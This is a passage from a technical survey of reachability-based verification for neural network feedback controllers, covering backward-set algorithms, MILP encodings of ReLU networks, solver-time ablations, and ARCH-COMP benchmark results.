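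### Why a network cannot simply run in reverse

For systems without neural networks, a change of variables can often turn a forward method into a backward one. This does not work for a ReLU network because the network has no inverse. A ReLU outputs 0 for every negative input, so an output of 0 leaves infinitely many possible inputs. Many weight matrices are also not invertible. For instance, a last layer that combines 50 neurons into one control input gives the same u for infinitely many combinations of neuron values. Passing a set backward through the layers can therefore produce an unbounded set.

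Some researchers design or train networks to be invertible, but a verification method that relied on this would exclude most existing controllers. Rober and colleagues first find a region that must contain the states they are looking for, then bound the network over that region with an ordinary forward tool, so they never pass a set backward through the network.

The result is an estimate, and whether it may include too many states or too few depends on its purpose. An *outer* estimate contains every state that the controller can drive into the target, and possibly others. If no initial state lies in an outer estimate of the states that lead to danger, the loop is safe. An *inner* estimate contains only states that are certain to reach the target, and may miss some. It can prove that the loop reaches a goal, but it cannot prove safety, because a missed state could be one of the initial states.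 Everett and colleagues had already given a formula for one-step inner estimates in their work on Reach-LP, but Rober and colleagues needed outer estimates.

### BReach-LP step by step

Their algorithm, BReach-LP, applies to linear plants x' = Ax + Bu + k with known limits on the control input. For each time step it does the following:

1. Ignore the network. Find the smallest box that contains every state from which *some* admissible control input reaches the target. This takes two linear programs per state variable.
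2. Use CROWN to compute affine bounds on the controller over this box.
3. Solve the same linear programs again, but now require u to lie between the affine bounds and x to lie in the first box. The result is a smaller box, which becomes the target for the next step back.

Take the scalar loop with the target [0.6, 0.8], and suppose the actuator limits u to [−1, 1]. Since x = x' − u, the first step gives the interval [−0.4, 1.8]. This overlaps the initial set [−1, 1], so it proves nothing yet. Over this interval, CROWN gives

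−0.16 − 0.41x ≤ u ≤ 0.16 − 0.59x.

The next state x + u therefore lies between 0.59x − 0.16 and 0.41x + 0.16. This range overlaps the target only if x is between about 1.07 and 1.63. The true set is [1.2, 1.6]. The estimate no longer overlaps [−1, 1], so the loop cannot enter the target in its first step.

The same affine bounds also give an inner estimate, the set of x for which the whole range of x + u lies inside the target. This set is the interval from 1.29 to 1.56.

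The outer estimate is sound if the network's outputs respect the control limits. When the controller drives a state x into the target, x and u = c(x) form a feasible point of both sets of linear programs, so neither can exclude x.

Splitting the first box into cells tightens the affine bounds, as it did for Reach-LP, but the third step then requires solving two linear programs per state variable for each cell.

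### Keeping the constraints from later steps

BReach-LP restarts from a box after every step, so it suffers from the wrapping effect. A state might be able to reach the next step's box but not the original target. ReBReach-LP, the second algorithm in the same paper, corrects this with another pass. To bound the states three steps before the target, it puts all three transitions into one linear program. Each later state must lie in the box that BReach-LP found for it, each control input must satisfy the affine bounds for its step, and the last state must lie in the original target. These symbolic steps add no binary variables, so the programs remain linear. The second pass also runs CROWN over the smaller boxes from the first, which gives tighter bounds.

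Rober and colleagues tested both algorithms on the double integrator and the ten-neuron controller from the Reach-LP experiments, and measured the error in the same way. BReach-LP took 1.35 seconds and had an error of 22.0 at the last step. ReBReach-LP took 3.38 seconds and reduced the error by 88 percent, to 2.7. The boxes were about 4.8 times the ideal width with BReach-LP and about 1.9 times with ReBReach-LP.

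In a longer follow-up, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), Rober, Katz and colleagues add the later constraints during the first pass, so no second pass is needed. They call this version HyBReach-LP. They also sped up the code by reusing the structure of the linear programs and skipping programs that could not enlarge the result. The table gives their new measurements on the same problem.

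| Algorithm | Time, original code | Time, faster code | Error at last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 1.54 s | 0.86 s | 24.5 |
| HyBReach-LP | 2.24 s | 0.84 s | 4.7 |
| ReBReach-LP | 3.41 s | 1.43 s | 3.0 |

With the faster code, HyBReach-LP takes no longer than BReach-LP and has about a fifth of its error, so there is little reason to use BReach-LP.

The follow-up also chooses which cells to split more selectively. The algorithm samples states in the first box, keeps those that the controller drives into the target, and draws a box around them. Every outer estimate must contain these states, so splitting inside that box is pointless. The algorithm splits the cell furthest from the box and stops splitting cells from which the target can't be reached. On the double integrator, this converged in 2 seconds to the same error as a uniform grid with 10,000 cells. A uniform grid with 144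 cells took 5 seconds and had not converged.

Even the finest grid leaves some error. Rober and colleagues attribute it to the boxes, which let a trajectory pass through states outside the true backward sets. The affine bounds also contribute, because the algorithm keeps only one pair for each later box, and splitting the current step's cells does not tighten those bounds.

### An obstacle with a way around on both sides

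For the collision test, the state is a robot's position in the plane and the controller chooses its velocity, so x' = x + u. The obstacle is a square with sides of length 2 around the origin. A network with two layers of 10 neurons imitates a vector field that flows around the obstacle, and the robot has nine steps to get past it.

When the robot starts to the left of the obstacle and entirely above its centre line, all trajectories pass above it, and Reach-LP proves safety. When the initial square is centred on the line, some trajectories go above and others below. Reach-LP's boxes then grow to cover both groups and the obstacle between them, so it cannot prove safety. This computation took 0.5 seconds. BReach-LP, also with 16 cells, took 2.35 seconds and proved safety, because its backward sets stayed close to the obstacle and never touched the initial square.

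Rober and colleagues argue that splitting the initial square would let Reach-LP succeed only if the split exactly followed the dividing line between the two groups. That seems too strong. A small enough cell stays small over nine steps even if it straddles the line, so a fine enough grid should also work. But the cells near the line might have to be tiny, and one would have to either know where the line is or refine the grid everywhere.

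They also retrained the network with a deliberate fault that steers the robot toward the obstacle from some directions. The fifth and sixth backward sets then overlapped the initial set, so ReBReach-LP correctly did not certify the controller.

Adding state variables makes the choice of cells more important. The follow-up includes a quadrotor with six state variables, modelled as three double integrators, and a controller with two layers of 20 neurons. The coarsest uniform grid that proved safety had five intervals per variable, or 15,625 cells, and took 3,796 seconds. Reusing and skipping linear programs reduced this to 1,365 seconds, and choosing the cells selectively reduced it to 28 seconds.

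In this case the first backward set lay entirely inside the target, so no state outside the target can enter it in one step. One backward step therefore proves that no such state can ever enter the target, as long as the quadrotor remains in the region the analysis covers. However, the target contains only states with speeds of up to 1 along each axis, so the proof does not rule out faster collisions unless the assumed operating region already excludes them.

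### Nonlinear plants and a fault in the heading angle

For nonlinear plants, Rober and colleagues replace the linear programs with MILPs and call the algorithm BReach-MILP. It relaxes the plant instead of the controller, enclosing the plant between OVERT's piecewise-linear bounds and encoding the ReLUs exactly. The algorithm first computes these bounds over the whole operating region to find the box from which some admissible control reaches the target. It then recomputes them over that smaller box, where they are tighter, and adds the network.

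They tested this on a version of the robot whose controller outputs a speed v and a heading θ. The position changes by v cos θ and v sin θ, which makes the plant nonlinear in the control inputs. The controller has three layers of 10 neurons. Concrete steps were enough to prove safety over nine steps.

The backward sets for the linear robot had stayed near the obstacle, but here they moved steadily to the right, away from it. Some states to the right of the obstacle therefore led back into it, which simulations from the first backward set confirmed. This happened because the heading was written as a number between 0 and 2π, and both ends of this range mean "right". The network had learned to output a heading near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere in between it has to output π, which means "left", straight into the obstacle.

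The robot in the test started on the left, on the opposite side from the fault, so the proof is still valid. With headings between −π and π, the same fault would have appeared on the left, and the controller would have been unsafe. A forward analysis from this initial set would not have revealed the problem.

### Hybrid zonotopes and the exact backward set

A box is a poor description of a backward set, which can be non-convex or fall into several pieces. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, compute the set exactly for linear plants with ReLU controllers. A *hybrid zonotope* consists of all points

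m + Gξ + Hβ with Jξ + Kβ = d,

where every entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1 and every entry of β is either −1 or 1. Each choice of β gives a polytope, so q binary entries can describe a union of up to 2^q polytopes. The graph of a ReLU consists of two line segments, which takes one binary entry. Connecting the neurons layer by layer gives the exact graph of the network, that is, all pairs (x, u) with u = c(x). The backward set contains the x of every pair for which Ax + Bu lies in the target. If the target is a hybrid zonotope, so is this set, and one obtains its matrices by stacking those of the network and the target, with no optimization at all.

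For a double integrator with a 15-neuron controller and limits on the control input, this gave five exact backward sets in 0.007 seconds. BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP with default settings reported a possible collision in this problem, although none can occur.

Analyzing the set takes more computation than constructing it. Checking whether it overlaps the initial set requires solving a MILP, and for the double integrator these MILPs took 0.56 seconds, 80 times as long as computing the sets. Every step back adds one binary variable per neuron, so five steps with a 500-neuron controller would need 2,500. Zhang and colleagues use one large interval for the inputs of all neurons, so even a stable ReLU gets a binary variable, and the loose bounds weaken the relaxation. Many combinations of the binary variables are also impossible. For a pendulum whose dynamics they had replaced with a 12-neuron network,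 the set five steps back had 60 binary variables but consisted of only 31 polytopes.

For a single safety question, this MILP describes the same trajectories as OVERT's feasibility query would for a linear plant, namely those that start in the initial set, follow the loop exactly for t steps and end in the unsafe set. If everything is exact, forward and backward analysis are therefore equivalent for that question. The advantage of the hybrid zonotope is that one can store it and compare it with many initial sets.

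Hybrid zonotopes have flat faces, so they cannot represent a nonlinear plant exactly. In *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023), the same group first encloses the plant, using either OVERT or a simpler approximation with a constant error margin. An enclosure built over the whole operating region is loose, so they compute the backward sets once, draw boxes around them, and rebuild the enclosure over those boxes. On a Duffing oscillator with a 15-neuron controller, they found that one round of this refinement removed most of the avoidable error and that further rounds did not help. OVERT's bounds gave tighter sets than the simpler approximation but required more continuous variables and constraints.

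### FABRIC's outer sets

FABRIC, which Akinwande and colleagues published in March 2026, combines backward sets for nonlinear plants with a forward analysis. Its backward part uses OvertPoly's polyhedral enclosures for the plant and the exact encoding of the ReLUs. To find the lower end of xᵢ one step before a target, it changes OvertPoly's one-step program to minimize xᵢ instead of the next state, and requires x' to lie in the target and x in the operating domain D. The main difficulty is that these constraints leave x almost free, and an enclosure over all of D is loose. BReach-LP and BReach-MILP use control limits to shrink the region, but tight limits are not always available.

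DRIP, a method for linear plants that Michael Everett, Rudy Bunel and Shayegan Omidshafiei published in 2023, takes the first outer estimate as the new domain and repeats the computation. In the scalar loop with loose control limits of ±10, BReach-LP's estimate of the states that enter [0.6, 0.8] is [−7.2, 4.5], which is too wide to be useful. Running CROWN again over this interval gives [−1.1, 4.5], and a third pass gives [0.37, 2.09]. Both ReLUs are stable over that last interval, so the fourth pass returns the exact set, [1.2, 1.6].

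Akinwande and colleagues extend this refinement to nonlinear plants and call the result DRiPy. Their network encoding is exact, so the improvement comes from rebuilding the plant's enclosures over smaller and smaller boxes. DRiPy stops when a pass shrinks the volume by less than about 1 percent, or after ten passes.

They compared it with the earlier MILP method, which they call HyBReach-MILP, over five symbolic steps. The benchmarks are TORA, the unicycle and an aircraft attitude model with six state variables. For each benchmark they trained three ReLU controllers of different sizes, and the table shows results for the middle-sized one.

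| Benchmark | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, one pass | DRiPy, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 1.1 s, volume 0.14 | 2.6 s, volume 0.16 | 5.2 s, volume 0.04 |
| Unicycle | 4,981 s, volume 1,700 | 55 s, volume 151 | 125 s, volume 42 |
| Attitude | 1,903 s, volume 373,000 | 91 s, volume 25,700 | 1,060 s, volume 125 |

On the attitude model, HyBReach-MILP's set fills more than 60 percent of the operating domain, so it is of little use. DRiPy's refined set has about 1/3,000 of that volume, which corresponds to sides almost four times shorter. The comparison is somewhat uneven because HyBReach-MILP often reached the limit of 900 seconds per solver call and returned whatever bound it had. On the attitude model, it also used coarser bounds on the plant to avoid further timeouts. On TORA, where time was not a problem, HyBReach-MILP was faster and slightly tighter than a single pass of DRiPy.

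### Inner sets for reaching a goal

To prove that the loop reaches a goal, FABRIC needs inner sets. With disturbances, a state can have several successors. An inner set may contain a state only if *all* of its successors lead to the goal, whereas one dangerous successor is enough to put a state in an outer set.

FABRIC finds inner sets by guessing and checking. It proposes a box and computes an outer forward set from it. If that forward set fits inside the goal, every state in the box is certain to reach the goal. The guess can therefore come from any source, including samples, without affecting soundness. CRISP, the variant that did best overall, spreads samples over the outer set, keeps those that reach the goal, and proposes the largest box it can fit inside their convex hull. Another variant, SHARP, shrinks the outer box toward its centre until the check succeeds. CLEAN looks for a large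 box that contains no samples that missed the goal. This approach suits irregular sets but needs binary variables.

Chelsea Sidrane and Jana Tumova published BURNS, the earlier tool for this task, in 2025. In Akinwande and colleagues' reimplementation, BURNS found inner sets for TORA that were up to 1.7 times as large as CRISP's, but it took about four times as long. On the unicycle, BURNS found no inner sets with positive volume, while CRISP found them in two to three minutes. BURNS also failed on the attitude model, where CRISP took about an hour and a half.

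### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC divides the horizon into F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the target. To prove safety, it checks that no forward set contains an unsafe state and that the last forward set does not overlap any of the B outer backward sets. To prove that the loop reaches the goal, it checks that the last forward set lies inside the inner backward set B steps before the goal. A backward step usually takes longer to compute than a forward step, so Akinwande and colleagues kept F to at least three quarters of the horizon. For the unicycle, they used 47 forward steps and 3 backward steps.

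The table compares the times for the middle-sized controllers with those of OvertPoly's forward analysis alone.

| Benchmark | Steps (F + B) | Forward only | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s |
| Attitude | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s |

The forward analysis checks both properties in one run, whereas FABRIC needs two. Over both runs combined, FABRIC was about twice as fast as the forward analysis on the unicycle, about half as fast on the attitude model and much slower on TORA. FABRIC's two runs repeat the same forward computation, so an implementation that did it only once would take less total time.

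Some of the gain on the unicycle may come simply from shortening a symbolic block. The forward analysis appears to use five symbolic blocks of ten steps, and FABRIC shortens the last one to seven. The time for a symbolic block can grow exponentially with its length, so a forward analysis that split its last block into seven steps and three might have saved much of the same time. Akinwande and colleagues do not report that comparison.

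It is also doubtful that all these runs ended in a proof. The paper's appendix defines TORA's goal as a box in which x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The motor influences the cart only through the term 0.1 sin x₃, and x₁ is below −0.7 after 20 steps whatever the motor does. The system is therefore outside the goal at the step where FABRIC's test requires it to be inside. TORA's safety property, however, holds for any controller, because the cart cannot reach the unsafe box around the origin.

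For the unicycle, the forward times almost match those for the retrained controllers in the longer OvertPoly paper, so the networks are probably the same. The final forward sets in that paper had volumes of 23 or more, while the goal here has a volume of 1, so the forward analysis is very unlikely to have proved that the car arrives. The appendix also limits the unicycle's operating domain to speeds up to 1, although the car starts at 1.5. Outer sets cannot contain states outside the domain, so the safety proof requires the car to have slowed down by step 47. The times still measure how much work each strategy gives the solver, but only the safety column can be read as a comparison of proofs.

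## What solver time buys

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper on Reluplex that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Sidrane and colleagues note. This result applies to every method that encodes the controller exactly, from Sherlock to FABRIC, but it concerns only the worst case. In practice, solver time varies enormously between loops that look similar.

### Why exact ReLU verification is hard

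When each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is affine. Solving one linear program then shows whether any input with that on/off pattern produces a forbidden output, so the hard part is finding a pattern that allows one.

A short construction shows that this can be as hard as 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Give a network one input x between 0 and 1 for each logical variable. Let x stand for the variable and 1 − x for its negation. The output is a sum with one term for each clause and one for each variable:

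- 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) for a clause whose three entries have the values a, b and c. This is 1 if a + b + c ≥ 1, and smaller otherwise.
- ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x) for a variable. This is 1 if x is 0 or 1, and smaller in between.

A 3-SAT formula with m clauses and n variables can be encoded as a network with a single hidden layer whose output reaches m + n only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause has at least one true literal. A fast method for computing the exact maximum of such a network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

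Controllers are usually far from this worst case. Verifying a network with k unstable ReLUs takes at most 2ᵏ linear programs, one for each on/off pattern of those ReLUs, however many stable neurons the network has. Controllers also have few inputs, whereas the construction needs one for each logical variable. In a single layer, each unstable ReLU switches along a flat boundary in the state space. With four state variables, 53 such boundaries create at most about 318,000 regions, far fewer than the 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) combinations of on and off. Further layers can add more regions.

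The number of neurons is a poor predictor of solving time. The largest car and TORA controllers in OVERT's experiments both have 300 neurons, but computing the reachable sets took less than 15 minutes for the car over ten steps and more than 18 hours for TORA over 15 steps. Sidrane and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of weights, which is below 2,000 for the car and above 20,000 for TORA. The number of layers probably matters too, since the car's controller has one hidden layer and TORA's has three. Bounds on neurons loosen from layer to layer, so more ReLUs have to be treated as unstable. The car also starts from a smaller set of states.

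Training can make a network easier to verify without changing its size. Sidrane and colleagues retrained a controller with three layers of 25 neurons, adding a penalty on the absolute values of the weights that pushes many of them to zero. They report that computing the reachable sets became significantly faster, but they give no figures and did not study how the penalty affects control.

A benchmark in a yearly tool competition gives a clearer comparison, although the tools there do not use MILPs. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of states instead of single points. The zonotope tool CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds.

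### Binary variables from the network and from the plant

Sidrane and colleagues built their first prototype of OVERT on Reluplex but switched to mixed-integer programming because it was faster. An OVERT program has binary variables for the controller's unstable ReLUs and for the pieces of the plant's bounds. Adding pieces did not immediately make the programs harder to solve, and the solver was significantly more sensitive to binary variables from the network. They give no table of measurements for this observation.

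A possible reason is that the sine in TORA enters the next value of x₂ with a factor of only 0.01, so the choice of piece barely changes the bound. The choice also depends on a single variable, x₃, whereas a neuron in the second layer depends on 100 neurons in the first. Accurate bounds for such a plant take little extra computation, which is why OVERT could keep their relative error below 2 percent.

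The unicycle differs because its difficulty comes mainly from the plant. Akinwande and colleagues counted five unstable ReLUs in its controller, while the products x₄ cos x₃ and x₄ sin x₃ each appear ten times in a block of ten symbolic steps. OVERT's observation is therefore a good guide for plants with one or two mild nonlinear terms, but not for plants that multiply state variables.

### Changing one part of OvertPoly at a time

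Comparisons between tools mix many differences. Akinwande and colleagues also ran OvertPoly with and without individual techniques, which isolates their effects better.

| Technique | Loop | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency graph | Pendulum | 2.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Dependency graph | Cruise control | 186 s | 12 s |
| McCormick envelopes | Unicycle, 5 steps | 20 s | 24 s |
| Strengthening cuts | TORA | 520 s | 305 s |
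| Strengthening cuts | Unicycle, 30 steps | 1,949 s | 2,285 s |
| Logarithmic encoding | TORA | 520 s | 354 s |
| Logarithmic encoding | Unicycle, 30 steps | 1,949 s | 1,634 s |

OvertPoly uses a dependency graph to leave irrelevant equations out of each program. This does not loosen the bounds, because the omitted equations do not constrain the variable being bounded. Cruise control gains the most because each of its six update equations involves only two or three state variables.

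Without the graph, OvertPoly would have been slower on cruise control than OVERTVerify, which took 111 seconds. So OvertPoly's advantage on that problem comes from the graph, and OVERTVerify could presumably use one too.

The same idea applies to symbolic steps. In TORA, a control input affects x₄ after one step, x₃ after two, x₂ after three and x₁ after four. A program that bounds x₁ after ten steps can therefore omit the last three copies of the controller.

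McCormick envelopes bound products more tightly than interval arithmetic does. Over five steps of the unicycle, they reduced the volume of the final set by 56 percent, shortening its sides by about 19 percent on average, and took 21 percent more time. Akinwande and colleagues expect the benefit to grow over longer horizons, because each step inherits the errors of the previous ones.

**Neuron bounds.** Loose bounds can make a stable ReLU look unstable, which adds an unnecessary binary variable. The basic version of OvertPoly uses MaxSens, which bounds how much each neuron's value can change as the inputs vary within a box. Replacing MaxSens with CROWN reduced the number of unstable ReLUs on TORA from 126 to 53. The reachable set stayed the same because the encoding is exact with either set of bounds.

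Removing 73 binary variables reduced run time by only 13 percent, even though it divided the number of conceivable activation patterns by 2⁷³. Most of these variables therefore cannot have caused much branching. Gurobi may have fixed their values early, because fixing a few neurons often determines others. The number of unstable ReLUs predicts run time better than the number of neurons does, but still only roughly.

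CROWN removed no unstable ReLUs on the unicycle. That controller has a single hidden layer, where simple bounds over a box are already exact.

Cuts can tighten the usual encoding of a ReLU, which uses bounds on the weighted sum of the inputs but not on each input. Suppose z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, so the sum lies between L = −2 and U = 2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 the true value is 0, but the linear relaxation allows z = 1 when the binary variable a is set to 0.5. The cut z ≤ 1 + x₂ is valid because x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ −1, and it lowers the bound at this point to 0.

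Ross Anderson and colleagues showed in 2020 that inequalities of this kind, one for each subset of a neuron's inputs, give the tightest linear relaxation of a single ReLU over a box. A neuron with 100 inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, so Akinwande and colleagues added only the first 100 inequalities in lexicographic order. This cut the time for TORA by 41 percent but increased it by 17 percent for the unicycle. They describe the TORA result as a 70 percent improvement, which is the increase in speed. The unicycle's network has only five unstable ReLUs, so there is little to tighten, but the solver still has to process the extra constraints. Anderson and colleagues suggested adding such inequalities only as needed, which might avoid this slowdown.

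**Logarithmic encoding.** OvertPoly's basic encoding gives each simplex its own binary variable. The logarithmic encoding numbers the simplices in binary and uses one variable per digit. A two-dimensional grid with ten intervals per axis has 200 triangles, so it needs eight binary variables. For each digit, one constraint allows weight on triangles with a 1 in that position only if the binary variable is 1, and another allows weight on triangles with a 0 there only if the variable is 0. Together, the eight variables select one triangle. This encoding needs more continuous variables because each triangle has its own three weights, which makes 600 weights on this grid instead of 121 (one per grid point).

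This reduced the time by 32 percent on TORA and 16 percent on the unicycle. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that the number of binary variables is probably not the main factor in solving time.

The smaller effects may be due to chance, because the paper gives only one time for each configuration, and a MILP solver's running time can change noticeably when the variables are reordered. TORA's plant has just one sine, so a reduction of almost a third from a better encoding of the plant is surprising. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the fifteenfold speedup from the dependency graph on cruise control.

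### Up to twenty symbolic steps of attitude control

Symbolic steps avoid the wrapping effect but make each program larger. To see how far this can go, Akinwande and colleagues used the aircraft attitude model, which has three angular velocities ω and three orientation variables ψ. The rate of change of ψ₁ includes the term

0.5 ω₁(ψ₁² + ψ₂² + ψ₃² + 1),

and the other orientation equations are similar. Since OvertPoly does not support the benchmark's sigmoid controller, they trained a ReLU network with twice as many neurons per layer. They then computed between one and 20 symbolic steps with each tool and recorded the cumulative time.

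OVERTVerify had taken more than three hours by the third step, while OvertPoly completed 20 steps in less than three hours, and its speed advantage grew with the number of steps. The gap in set size also grew, but in OVERTVerify's favor. After 20 steps, its sets were several orders of magnitude smaller in volume. In six dimensions, a factor of 1,000 in volume corresponds to a factor of about 3.2 in width.

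Both tools encode the ReLUs exactly, so the difference in tightness comes from how they encode the plant. OVERTVerify leaves the solver to keep the parts of each product consistent, whereas OvertPoly combines their bounds before the solver starts. OvertPoly's programs are therefore smaller, but its bounds are looser, especially for terms with three factors such as ω₁ψ₁².

Akinwande and colleagues conclude that OVERTVerify would probably time out under the usual limits. That conclusion holds for a single long block. But OVERTVerify could also restart from a box every two steps, and the experiment does not show whether its sets after 20 steps would then be larger or smaller than OvertPoly's. Akinwande and colleagues also do not report whether either tool's sets were tight enough to prove the safety property.

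### One TORA controller in six runs

Sherlock, OVERT and OvertPoly have analysed the same TORA controller, a network with three layers of 100 neurons that Dutta and colleagues trained. The table also includes a second Sherlock run, from the 2019 competition, and an OVERTVerify run from the OvertPoly paper. Horizons and control periods are in the model's time units.

| Run | Plant model | Control period | Horizon | What the tool proved | Time |
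|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock, original paper | differential equation | 1 | 20 | all variables stay in [−2, 2] | 37 s |
| Sherlock, competition | differential equation | 1 | 20 | the state stays in a safe box | 19 s |
| OVERT, reachable sets | time step 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | x₁ stays in [−2, 2] | over 18 h |
| OVERT, feasibility queries | time step 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | x₁ stays in [−2, 2] | under 9 min |
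| OVERTVerify, concrete steps | time step 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | all variables stay in [−2, 2] | 984 s |
| OvertPoly, concrete steps | time step 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | all variables stay in [−2, 2] | 562 s |

The safe box in the competition run is uncertain. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) gives it as [−1, 1] in three dimensions, although TORA has four state variables. Sasaki and colleagues give [−2, 2] for all four.

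The last column is not a fair ranking of the tools, because the runs used different plant models, control periods, horizons and computers. The computers ranged from a 2.5 GHz Core i5 machine to a 28-core server.

The control period alone can determine whether a property is true. In the 2026 competition, CORA and two other tools proved that a pendulum controller reaches its safe range in time if it reads the state every 0.05 seconds. The interval tool immrax, which assumes that the controller reacts continuously, found a trajectory that misses the safe range with the same network and plant.

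Only the last two rows allow a direct comparison of tools, because Akinwande and colleagues ran both on the same processor and problem. The two sets of OVERT results allow a rough comparison of symbolic and concrete steps. Sidrane and colleagues computed symbolic sets every five steps and needed over 18 hours for 15 steps. With concrete steps, the same software covered 20 steps in 16 minutes. The concrete run used a newer processor and a newer version of Gurobi, which must explain part of the speedup, but hardly a factor of more than 60. The extra precision of the symbolic sets was unnecessary for the proof, because the property holds for any controller.

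### Optimization-based tools in the ARCH-COMP competition

Since 2019, the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems has included neural controllers in its friendly competition, ARCH-COMP. Developers run their tools on shared benchmarks, most of which use differential equations. The organizers do not rank the tools.

In the first edition, Sherlock verified four of the five benchmarks: cruise control, TORA, the unicycle and a plant with three state variables. NNV, which propagates sets through the network and uses CORA for the plant, produced reachable sets for cruise control and TORA. It ran out of memory on the plant with three state variables, which Sherlock finished in 41 seconds. The third tool, Verisig, rewrites sigmoid and tanh networks as differential equations. It could not handle ReLUs, so its developers retrained the controllers and obtained results for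 parts of two benchmarks.

None of the three completed the remaining benchmark, a pole on a cart whose controller always pushes with full force to the left or right. Verisig had to follow both options wherever the direction was uncertain. It split the initial set into 100 cells, which took about 16 minutes each on average, and covered half a second of motion.

The 2019 times are hard to compare. On cruise control, Sherlock took less than 4 seconds to cover one twentieth of the range of the front car's starting position, so the full range would take about 80 seconds. *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) reports 305 seconds for NNV on the full range, on a different computer.

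OVERT and VenMAS, which both solve MILPs, took part in ARCH-COMP in 2020. Tools that propagate sets then became dominant. The developers of POLAR, which had run faster than Sherlock without using MILPs, helped write the *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022). The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV as the 2025 participants. All except NNV returned in 2026, and none of those four, as their developers describe them, solves MILPs.

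Three of the 2026 benchmarks are close to ones that Sherlock verified in 2019.

| Benchmark | Sherlock, 2019 | CORA, 2026 | CROWN-Reach, 2026 | JuliaReach, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | under 4 s for 1/20 of the range | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| TORA | 19 s | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Unicycle | 329 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |

CROWN-Reach is the most similar to Sherlock among the newer tools. Both use Flow* for the plant and give Flow* a description of the control input that depends on the state. CROWN-Reach gets this description from CROWN's affine bounds, while Sherlock uses regression and MILPs.

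The newer tools were 30 to 45 times as fast as Sherlock on the unicycle problem, but avoiding MILPs can explain little of that speedup. MILPs and local search took less than 2 percent of Sherlock's time, about 6 seconds, and Flow* took almost all the rest. TORA better shows the effect of avoiding MILPs, because MILPs and local search took 88 percent of Sherlock's time there. CROWN-Reach was more than six times as fast on TORA, though seven years of progress in hardware and software may account for part of the difference.

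Software improvements alone can cut run time substantially. JuliaReach took 232 seconds on TORA in 2025 and 66 seconds in 2026, on the same hardware, after its developers reworked its Taylor model libraries.

The newer tools often make up for looser bounds by splitting the initial set. On TORA, CROWN-Reach used 12 cells and JuliaReach used 240, whereas Sherlock analysed the whole set at once in its original paper. An exact treatment of the controller can therefore reduce the need for splitting. The advantage is modest with four state variables, because JuliaReach needed only about 0.3 seconds per cell and the cells can run in parallel. Splitting becomes more demanding in larger problems. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, six of which start from a range of values, CROWN-Reach used 1,024 cells and took almost an hour, while CORA verified the same problem in 33 seconds.

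MILP tools may be absent from recent editions of the competition for reasons other than poor performance. Participation is voluntary, and the competition mostly requires proofs about differential equations, while OVERT and OvertPoly work with update rules. Several controllers also use sigmoid or tanh functions, which exact ReLU encodings do not cover. These mismatches matter when choosing a tool, but they are little evidence of how useful exact ReLU encodings are on problems that suit them.

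The competition also provides little evidence about large networks. Sasaki and colleagues note that none of the controllers has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers, the same limits the organizers reported in 2019. The benchmarks that the tools still struggle with are difficult for reasons other than network size. No tool has verified the spacecraft docking benchmark, in which the safety limit is a nonlinear function of position and speed. In the current cart-pole problem, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so errors can accumulate over 500 steps. CORA verified it only with the initial set shrunk to 40 percent of its width in each dimension.
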